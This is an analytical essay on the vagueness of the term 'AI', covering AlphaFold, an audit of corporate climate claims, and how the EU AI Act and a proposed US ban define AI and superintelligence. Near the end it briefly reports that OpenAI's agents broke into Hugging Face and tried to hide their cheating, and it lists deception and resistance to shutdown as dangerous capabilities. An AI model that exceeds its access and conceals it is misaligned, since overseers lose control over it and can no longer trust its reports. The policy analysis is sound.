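In *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) imagine a world where "vehicle" is the only word for cars, bicycles, buses and spacecraft. People there argue about whether vehicles are good for the environment without realising that one side means bicycles and the other means trucks. When they read that a breakthrough in rocketry has made vehicles faster, they call their car dealers to ask when the new models will arrive. Someone who hears that AI has won a Nobel Prize and expects better science from a chatbot is making much the same mistake. The roboticist Rodney Brooks repeated the comparison in the AAAI's 2025 report (quoted in Language Log's *"AI" == "vehicle"?*), adding that almost anything people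 said about "vehicles" would be true of only a small fraction of them.

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast generative AI, which they say has made genuine progress, with "predictive AI", which companies and governments use to forecast what will happen to individual people. They say predictive AI often doesn't work, and that its sellers profit from the excitement about AI. In one case, a program estimated that an 85-year-old patient would be ready to leave care in 17 days. Her insurer stopped paying at that point, although she was in severe pain and couldn't push a walker unaided.

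The term "predictive AI" can also be too broad, since it covers both AlphaFold and systems that predict what a defendant will do next. AlphaFold's predictions are excellent because a protein's sequence largely determines its shape, while a defendant's behavior depends on much more than his age and criminal record.

Some critics separate the technologies more sharply. In Princeton Engineering's interview *AI Snake Oil*, Kapoor says that the technologies people call AI "often have nothing to do with each other". The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 claims that statistical models of protein folding and large language models "really have nothing in common". Bender, more mildly, accepts that some of these systems may share components, but says that each is built for its own purpose, and that using one name for all of them creates the illusion of a single machine that learns flexibly.

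The newsletter's claim is wrong about AlphaFold. Jumper and colleagues built much of their network from attention, the transformer's central mechanism, and they note that its success with language inspired others to try it on proteins. They also hid parts of the protein sequences and trained the network to fill them in, a technique they took from BERT, an early language model. AlphaFold 3 added diffusion, another technique from generative AI. Bender's description is better, though it no longer fits everything on her list, since one chatbot can now translate, transcribe speech and make images.

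Progress in one AI system can be evidence about another when they share methods. AlphaZero is the clearest example. In 2017 it showed that a neural network could surpass all human players through practice that was scored exactly, and laboratories later used the same general idea to train language models on mathematics. AlphaZero's success gave some reason to expect this, even though it only played board games.

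AlphaFold is weaker evidence for superintelligence. When Jumper's team removed parts of the system one at a time, they found that many mechanisms contributed to its accuracy, and that some of the important ones, such as the triangle updates, rely on the geometry of molecules. Its success is therefore a good reason to expect progress on scientific problems that have good data and a precise test, but only a slight reason to expect general intelligence.

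### Building specialists on purpose

If narrow systems can do so much, perhaps nobody needs to build a general one. An early proposal of this sort is "tool AI", a term that Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used in 2012. A tool in his sense works out an answer and shows it to a person, who decides what to do, much as a map program suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user. Tools can be general, like a chatbot that only answers questions, and some narrow systems aren't tools, like a trading program that buys and sells shares by itself. AlphaFold is both narrow and a tool, which is why it appeals to people who want the benefits of AI without the danger.

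*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, March 2026) proposes replacing one giant model with many small language models, each an expert in one field, and a coordinating model that divides questions among them. The paper calls this "domain-specific superintelligence". To assess a new drug, for example, the coordinating model would send parts of the question to a biochemistry model and a legal model, which would then reconcile their findings. Only the models needed for a question would run, so Belova's team expects the system to use far less energy.

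To train each expert, the team would start with an explicit map of its field, such as a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between things. Suppose a graph records that drug A blocks an enzyme and that the enzyme breaks down drug B. A program can follow the two links to write a question about a patient who takes both drugs, with the answer that drug B will build up in the body. Thousands of such questions would teach the model to combine facts as well as recall them. Belova and colleagues think large models reason deeply only in mathematics and coding because those fields already have explicit structures like this.

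Using a knowledge graph is a sensible way to make a small model reliable, but "superintelligence" means more than that. A knowledge graph contains what experts already know. Combining its facts may produce conclusions that nobody has noticed, but AlphaFold also had measured protein shapes to learn from, and AlphaZero had the results of millions of games, which helped them surpass earlier methods. In most fields a graph has no equivalent source of new information. No single expert model would meet Bostrom's definition either, but Belova's team expects a large enough society of them to approach the breadth of AGI. If it did, the society as a whole could become a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, even though every model in it was narrow.

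General models are now doing specialised work too. In 2024 DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. A year later it reached gold with Deep Think, a version of its general model Gemini. But mathematics suits language models unusually well, so this result doesn't show that a general model will replace AlphaFold.

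A general agent may not have to match AlphaFold's abilities itself, because it can run AlphaFold as it would a calculator. Sloan describes a future version of Claude that, while searching for a new superconductor, builds its own specialised program to simulate materials. An agent with access to such programs would have their abilities as well as its own, so the combined system would not be narrow even if each program were.

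## An audit of 154 claims that AI helps the climate

Technology companies often say that AI will prevent more greenhouse gas emissions than it causes. As with AlphaFold, it matters which AI they mean. In *The AI Climate Hoax*, Joshi (2026) examined 154 claims that AI cuts emissions and classed 150 of them as being about "traditional" AI, such as programs that forecast the wind or interpret satellite pictures. Only four were about chatbots and other generative tools for the general public. He blames these tools for most of the climate damage from AI's growth.

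Ketan Joshi is an energy analyst who has worked for renewable energy companies. Environmental groups including Beyond Fossil Fuels, Stand.earth and Friends of the Earth US commissioned the report and released it in February 2026, during an international AI summit in Delhi.

### How Joshi sorted the claims

Joshi took the claims from eight prominent sources. Two are chapters of *Energy and AI*, a 2025 report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments. Four come from Microsoft: a sustainability report, a web page, a 2023 "playbook" and a comment in *Nature* by one of its senior scientists. The other two are Google's 2025 environmental report and a research article by the economist Nicholas Stern and his colleagues.

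In September and October 2025 he split these texts into separate claims and entered each in a spreadsheet, which anyone can download. He recorded what type of AI each claim was about, mostly using the IEA's definitions.

| Type of AI | Example | Joshi's heading |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | better wind forecasts | traditional |
| Computer vision | detecting regrowth of vegetation in satellite images | traditional |
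| Physical | an automated laboratory that makes materials for solar panels | traditional |
| Narrow generative | a chatbot trained only on the reports of the UN's climate panel | traditional |
| Unclear (17 claims) | too little information, or several types at once | traditional |
| Consumer generative (4 claims) | ChatGPT or Gemini | generative |

He also recorded the strongest evidence that each source cited for its claim. This was published academic research for only 26% of the claims, company publications for 29%, and news outlets, campaign groups, other institutions or unpublished papers for 8%. The sources cited nothing for 36% of the claims.

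All four claims about consumer tools come from Microsoft's playbook. One is that generative AI helps people who work on sustainability digest large amounts of information. Another is that GitHub Copilot can help programmers write code up to 55% faster. Neither claim includes an emissions figure, and faster programming is as useful to an oil company as to a wind farm. Joshi found no case in which ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot had led to substantial, verifiable emissions cuts.

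### From a cruise ship to "AI"

One of the claims in the IEA's report is that "AI-powered energy optimisation systems" cut fuel use by 5% across the fleet of Carnival, the world's largest cruise company. The IEA's reference is to a website called Sailor Speaks. Joshi looked it up and found a site that names no human authors and consists mostly of long articles without references. (One of his notes points to Wikipedia's guide to recognising AI-generated text, so he apparently suspects that a chatbot wrote them.)

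Even if the 5% figure is right, the claim is about controlling how ships use energy, and nothing in it suggests that a chatbot was involved. Without a proper source, nobody can tell how much of the saving came from the software and how much from newer ships or slower sailing. The IEA's report still uses it as an example of what AI can do for the climate. When the IEA presented the report, it concluded that under the right conditions AI's potential benefits in the energy sector would "far outweigh" the emissions from the electricity AI uses. That conclusion comes from a model, which may not include Carnival's ships, but examples like this one make the total easier to believe and so help to justify data centres that mostly do other work.

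Google's best-known figure has an even weaker origin. In late 2023 it began claiming that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10% by 2030, roughly what the European Union emits in a year. Mother Jones' *Big Tech's claims that AI can help fix the climate crisis* (2026), a reprint of a Guardian article, traces the figure to a report Google commissioned from the consulting firm BCG. That report cited a 2021 BCG blog post, which attributed the figure to the firm's "experience with clients". The post is older than ChatGPT, so that experience can't have included it. Google repeated the figure in an April 2025 policy proposal for the EU.

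Joshi's third example is less damning than he suggests. Google's Solar API uses computer vision to map how much solar power rooftops could produce. Google estimates that the American installations it supported in 2024 will save around 6 million tonnes of greenhouse gases over their lifetime, about 6,000 times the emissions from running the model that year. Joshi objects that this figure includes savings from panels that people would have installed anyway. (He also describes the saving as made in 2024, although the Google passage he quotes says "lifetime".) But even if the tool was responsible for only one installation in a hundred, it would save about 60,000 tonnes, 60 times its own emissions. The tool is probably good for the climate, though nobody knows by how much.

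### How far to trust the count

Groups that campaign against fossil fuels commissioned the audit, and Joshi shares their views. He compares generative AI to fossil fuels in *Does Generative AI "Work"?* (Joshi, 2026), and *Reports* (Joshi, 2026) shows that he has also worked for Greenpeace. Readers can check for bias using his published spreadsheet, but he does not mention a second person sorting the claims independently.

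The unclear claims hardly affect the result. Even if all 17 were about consumer chatbots, 133 of the 154 claims, or 86%, would still be about something else. The narrow generative systems are a bigger problem. Joshi counts a chatbot trained only on climate reports as traditional AI because companies run such systems on a much smaller scale, but it produces new text, so it is generative AI in the ordinary sense. The report doesn't say how many claims are about such systems. His 97% is therefore the share of claims that aren't about mass-market tools, which is not quite the share that aren't about generative AI.

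He also gave every claim equal weight, though a single improvement to electricity grids could cut emissions more than a hundred small projects combined. Some of the claims mention only lower costs or better efficiency, not lower emissions. He left out the mathematical models behind the largest totals, including those of the IEA and Stern's team, so the audit casts doubt on those totals but doesn't show where the models go wrong.

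A claim with no reference may be true, and one that cites a published paper may be false. Some academic papers, for example, repeated Google's 5 to 10% figure, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Big Tech Says Generative AI Will Save the Planet, Without Much Proof*. Published research is cited for 26% of the claims. *Big Tech’s AI Climate Hoax*, a press release from Climate Action Against Disinformation, one of the groups behind the report, calls the other 74% "unproven", and RESET's *New Report* calls them "unsubstantiated". Joshi is more careful, writing that his results don't suggest AI will have no climate benefits and that some of the examples include measured cuts in emissions.

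The audit's failure to find a climate benefit from chatbots doesn't show that there is none, especially since the search covered eight sources and ended in October 2025. The effects of a general tool are also hard to measure because they are spread over millions of small tasks. Still, Google and Microsoft sell chatbots and had a strong incentive to mention a good example, so their silence is some evidence that they didn't have one.

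The energy comparison is less certain than the count because Joshi relies on projections, not measurements, of how much electricity each kind of AI uses. In the projections for 2030, by the electrical equipment maker Schneider Electric, generative AI uses six to 14 times as much as traditional AI, depending on the scenario. Schneider may also have defined the two kinds differently from Joshi. Better figures would have to come from the technology companies, which don't publish how much of their electricity goes to AI.

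According to the IEA, data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. It estimates, with great uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 15% of that, or roughly 0.2% of the world total. More worryingly, the IEA expects data centres to use twice as much electricity by 2030, with half of the increase coming from the type of server most associated with AI. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Great Green AI Hoax Machine*, the IEA also expects gas and coal to supply over 40% of the added demand. Joshi finds that most of the big technology companies are moving away from their climate targets, in most cases even after they subtract their purchases of renewable energy.

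Google told the Guardian that its estimates rest on "a robust substantiation process grounded in the best available science". That defends its numbers but doesn't address the complaint that Google mixes different technologies. Microsoft declined to comment, and the IEA didn't respond. Sasha Luccioni, who works on AI and climate at Hugging Face and wasn't involved in the report, supported its main distinction. She said that the AI people call bad for the planet is mostly generative, while the AI they call good is often predictive or "old-school".

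### One technology's benefit, another's cost

AI as a whole could be good for the climate without giving anyone a reason to build more chatbots. To use invented numbers, suppose traditional AI saves 100 million tonnes of emissions a year and causes 5 million, while generative AI saves 2 million and causes 50 million.

| | Saves | Causes | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional AI | 100 | 5 | 95 |
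| Generative AI | 2 | 50 | −48 |
| All AI | 102 | 55 | 47 |

A company could truthfully say that AI saves nearly twice as much as it emits, but without generative AI the net saving would be 95 million tonnes instead of 47 million. Someone deciding whether to build a data centre for chatbots needs the second row, which the total doesn't show. Joshi makes the vehicle comparison with a maker of private jets that calls its product "transport" and takes credit for bicycles. Google at least avoids this mistake in its sentence about the Solar API, because it compares one program's benefit, however inflated, with the same program's emissions.

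Adding the two technologies together is reasonable if people can't have one without the other. David Rolnick, who led a 2019 survey of ways machine learning could help the climate, says they can. His survey supports him, since it listed many uses three years before ChatGPT came out. The two technologies still share some methods, as AlphaFold and language models do, and income from chatbots may pay for research on forecasting. A general agent that builds and runs specialised climate models would connect them more closely. In that case, a company that wants to credit its chatbots with the benefits of those models should have to show how much of the benefit would disappear without the chatbots.

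Joshi mentions in passing that some industry leaders expect superintelligent AI to solve climate change. They are setting the emissions of existing data centres against the benefits of a system that nobody has built. His audit can't show whether such a system is near, because a technology's energy efficiency and the honesty of its advertising don't establish whether it will lead to superintelligence.

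Critics can make the same mistake in reverse, by blaming a wind-forecasting program for the emissions of all data centres, which also run chatbots, video streaming and much else. Traditional AI can also add to emissions. Oil and gas companies use AI to speed up exploration and extract more, and at least some of that software is probably what Joshi calls "traditional". *The truth behind AI's climate claims* (Freudenstein, 2026) cites a newer study which found that AI currently does more to increase oil and gas production than to cut emissions. The same kind of forecasting program could help to run a wind farm or an oil field, so its effect on the climate depends on who uses it as well as on how much electricity it needs.

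## How laws and governments define AI and superintelligence

Lawmakers have to define what they regulate, and their definitions differ widely. The European Union's AI Act covers nearly every kind of AI and doesn't mention superintelligence. A bill in the US Congress would ban superintelligence. President Trump now calls AI in general "super intelligence".

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input "how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". Under this definition every AI system generates something, even if only a number, so the law covers programs that forecast wind as well as chatbots. It leaves out programs that only follow rules written entirely by people. For example, it usually covers a program that learned from past loans which applicants were likely to repay, but not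 a points table that a bank's staff wrote by hand.

The Act doesn't define generative AI. It deals separately with two properties that people tend to merge, how broad a system is and how it makes its output. For breadth, it defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. The preamble gives large generative models as a typical example. For output, it requires developers to label synthetic audio, images, video and text with marks that other software can detect, and requires anyone who publishes a deepfake to disclose it. The marking duty applies to narrow image generators as well as to ChatGPT.

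ChatGPT's arrival is part of the reason for this structure, with its separate rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission's first draft, from April 2021, mostly based duties on a system's purpose, such as scoring loan applicants or sorting job applications. That works badly for a chatbot, which has no single purpose. National governments had begun adding rules on general-purpose AI before ChatGPT came out, and they agreed on their version of the law six days after its release. The European Parliament went further in June 2023, adding duties for "foundation models" and extra ones for generative systems. The compromise of December 2023 replaced these with the present rules for general-purpose models. Regulation of generated content began before ChatGPT, since the 2021 draft already included a duty to disclose deepfakes.

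The strictest rules for these models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is

6 × parameters × training tokens,

so a model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, comes out just above the line. Engineers choose both numbers in advance, and the developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. The developer can then argue that the model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission can add smaller models that it considers dangerous.

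### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty" for companies. It would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. Republicans controlled Congress at the time, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass. After the November elections, Sanders called on "the new Democratic majority" to ban superintelligence.

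The definition changed between the two dates. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, first defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is roughly AGI. If language models had already reached AGI, as Chen and his colleagues claimed, this wording would have banned existing products.

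The press release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, sets a higher threshold, describing an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports nearly the same definition from the bill's text.

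A system would also count as superintelligence under this definition if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, even if its abilities were narrow. A program that could only design and release lethal viruses might qualify, though it would be narrow AI by Bostrom's definition.

Two earlier documents define superintelligence more strictly. The Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed it, and a draft bill on data centres from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes its demand. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues,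 November 2025) proposes a treaty to establish such a prohibition. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.

| Text | How good, compared with people | Over what range |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar, 3 September 2026 | equal or better | a broad range of domains or tasks |
| Sanders and Casar, 23 September 2026 | better | most domains |
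| Statement on Superintelligence | significantly better than all humans | essentially all cognitive tasks |
| Scher and colleagues | substantially smarter | all cognitive tasks |
| Bostrom | greatly better | virtually all domains |

Even the later version of the bill would cover systems that Bostrom wouldn't call superintelligent, since a system could be slightly better than people in most fields and much worse in the rest. The sponsors also don't specify which people they mean. A frontier agent may well beat the average adult at most written tasks, but agents still fell below the standard that Epoch AI expects of its own staff. A company facing a criminal charge would dispute the comparison group, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give people fair notice of what it forbids.

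### Recognising one before it is finished

Inspectors can't apply the bill's definition directly until the forbidden system more or less exists. While a model is still being trained, nobody can test what the finished system will do, and its abilities will depend partly on a harness that engineers may not have written yet, as GPT-6 Astra's did on ARC-AGI-3. The second half of the definition, whether a machine can disempower humanity, is even harder to test, because letting the machine try would be too dangerous.

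The bill therefore relies on indirect signs. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing a system and get its approval before releasing one. The bill also lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify the system's own functions.

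Evaluators can look for these precursors in an unfinished model, but the list could cover a great deal. Any model that writes fiction can write a convincing lie, and an agent that rewrites its own tools is loosely modifying its own functions. Roll Call reports that the bill bans systems that display the precursors, whereas Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. If the bill does ban such systems, a literal reading of the list could remove many current products from the market.

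Computing is much easier to count, and several proposals use it:

| Text | Training operations | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | more than 10^25 | presumed systemic risk, with extra duties |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10^25 or more | development paused until the department has set rules |
| S. 2938, a US Senate bill of 2025 | more than 10^26 | no release unless the developer complies with federal testing |
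| Scher and colleagues' treaty | more than 10^24 | forbidden |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | 10^22 to 10^24 | allowed only with approval and monitoring |

LegisLetter's *S. 2938* gives the threshold for the Senate bill, which doesn't try to ban superintelligence. According to the text on Congress.wiki, the bill's testing programme would help Congress judge whether AI could reach superintelligence and would propose responses, possibly including nationalisation.

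The thresholds differ by a factor of 100 partly because they serve different aims, and partly because nobody knows how much computing is dangerous. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because of that uncertainty. They define superintelligence more strictly than the bill does but would stop developers much sooner, before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research. Their limit would forbid anyone to train a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations and which hardly anyone would call superintelligent.

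A fixed threshold also gets weaker as methods improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, roughly the rate that Cunningham's team used, then a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 10^25 in about two years. Soon afterwards, an equally capable model would fall below both the EU's threshold and the bill's. Scher's team would also restrict research on better algorithms, but inspectors can't track ideas the way they track chips.

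The chip rules would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, 16 of them would reach 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. So a small group could secretly train a model that required approval, but training a forbidden one would be very slow.

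### Trump's new word for AI

The day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the US would stop using the word "artificial". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he said government documents would change to "the much more accurate term 'super' as opposed to 'artificial'", because "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. His explanation makes clear that he was renaming AI as a whole. Common Dreams concludes that he didn't know "superintelligence" already had a specific meaning, which is plausible, but the speech doesn't prove it.

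Later names fit this reading. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, the Associated Press reported. These measures are ways to supervise companies that already sell AI. In September, ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* described Trump's plan for an "AI Force" with an "AI czar". By 4 October, when Trump named Jay Clayton to lead it, the force had become the "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo.

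After President Xi Jinping's visit in late September, Washington announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the United States and China. Reuters reported that Beijing valued Washington's use of the term, but the Chinese statement called the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

The new usage has already led American politicians to talk past each other. "We will only encourage superintelligence," Trump said at the UN. Casar replied that experts warn superintelligence could kill countless people, and added, "But Donald Trump says he wants to encourage it." As Trump uses the word, he was promising to support the AI industry, but Casar uses it for the technology his bill would ban. They do disagree about regulation, since Trump also promised not to rein in the technology, but a listener could easily conclude that the president had endorsed machines that outperform humanity.

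The confusion could get worse. If the talks with China ever produce a promise to limit "super intelligence", the two governments will have to decide whether the promise covers a future machine or every chatbot and weather model. A voter who has picked up the new usage may think a ban on superintelligence would take away the software she uses at work. An official could cite the accord as proof that the government has dealt with superintelligence, although auditing today's companies is very different from the prohibition that the Statement's signers want.

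### Four systems under each definition

The definitions are easiest to compare when applied to the same four systems: an image generator, AlphaFold, a credit-scoring program that learned from past loans, and a frontier agent of late 2026. The answers for the EU Act and the bill are interpretations of their wording, not court rulings.

| | Image generator | AlphaFold | Credit scoring | Frontier agent |
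|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI system | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| EU: general-purpose model | yes, if large enough | no | no | yes |
| EU: must mark generated content | yes | no | no | yes |
| US bill: advanced AI, to be paused | only if trained on a very large scale | no | no | yes |
| US bill: superintelligence | no | no | no | disputed |
| Statement, and Scher and colleagues: superintelligence | no | no | no | no |
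| Trump: "super intelligence" | yes | yes | yes | yes |

All four fall under both the EU's broadest category and Trump's new term, so neither distinguishes between them. The EU's narrower categories do. The EU treats credit scoring as high-risk, with requirements for data quality and human oversight, because an error can lead to someone being refused a loan. Credit scoring is technically the least impressive of the four, and it is far from meeting any definition of superintelligence except Trump's.

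AlphaFold 3 generates the shapes it predicts, but the Act's duty to mark synthetic content covers only audio, images, video and text. The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. The US bill's pause would not apply to a specialised program like AlphaFold, which took far fewer than 10^25 operations to train. Casar told reporters that he looks forward to AI's "medical breakthroughs", but the ones Amodei expects depend on new general models, which Casar's bill would delay.

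The general-purpose row also involves a judgement. In guidelines published in 2025, the Commission suggested counting models that turn text into images as general-purpose if their training took more than 10^23 operations, but not a model of similar size that only plays chess or forecasts the weather. Morris and colleagues' grid treats an image generator as narrow because it does one kind of task, so researchers and regulators can classify the same system differently. Regulators have reason to treat image models as general-purpose because other companies can build them into many products.

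### Present harms and early bans

Some critics think governments shouldn't be arguing about superintelligence at all. An opinion article in ITWeb argues that an agenda built around a hypothetical machine can distract from insecure products, surveillance and the electricity that data centres use. It also warns of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules of the government that should be supervising them. A firm that promises extraordinary abilities can present itself as the indispensable adviser on how to control them. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted by Common Dreams, says the danger comes from the people who control the technology, and that "There is no risk superintelligence is coming."

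The ITWeb article doesn't depend on that prediction, and accepts that future risks deserve investigation. It argues that attention is limited, but offers no evidence that talk of superintelligence has displaced other regulation. The EU Act covers both credit scoring and the largest models. But in Congress, where time is scarcer, a fight over a ban that is unlikely to pass might well displace a law on incident reporting that could pass.

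Supporters of a ban worry more about timing. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has said that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, and Representative Yassamin Ansari said in November that "it can't wait until 2027". She was responding to Alexandr Wang's warning, after the Riemann proof, that superintelligence was arriving. The bill's supporters within the industry include a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind.

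In their view, a clear definition may come too late to be useful. Researchers could agree on what counts as superintelligence once they had one to examine, but by then the law would have failed. This is a good argument for a cautious proxy such as computing, even one that stops some harmless models, but a poor one for putting a vague definition into a criminal law. Scher's treaty shows that lawmakers can separate the two, because it uses "superintelligence" to explain its purpose and training operations to define what is forbidden. However, if superintelligence is decades away, a low threshold would delay useful systems for years without preventing anything.

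Both sides use the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents to support their case. Sanders cited it when he announced the bill, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), which adds that the agents tried to hide their cheating. The ITWeb article argues, correctly, that such incidents don't establish superintelligence. It says investigators should look at permissions, exposed credentials and poor supervision. But the agents' attempt to hide their cheating is also evidence about how well companies control the systems they already have, and tighter permissions don't fully solve that problem.

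The two sides may disagree less about practical measures than about vocabulary. A government could test models for help with biological weapons, unauthorised cyberattacks and resistance to shutdown without deciding whether any of these is a step towards superintelligence. All three are on the sponsors' list of dangerous capabilities and would be worth preventing even if the system never became more intelligent. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but did not support the ban, calling for "a more measured approach".

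Acting early also works less well if other countries don't do the same. Scher's team estimates that an American pause alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that an agreement between the two countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years. Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry oppose a mandatory pause without an international deal. His bill would direct the government to seek such a deal, but the pause at home would start at once.
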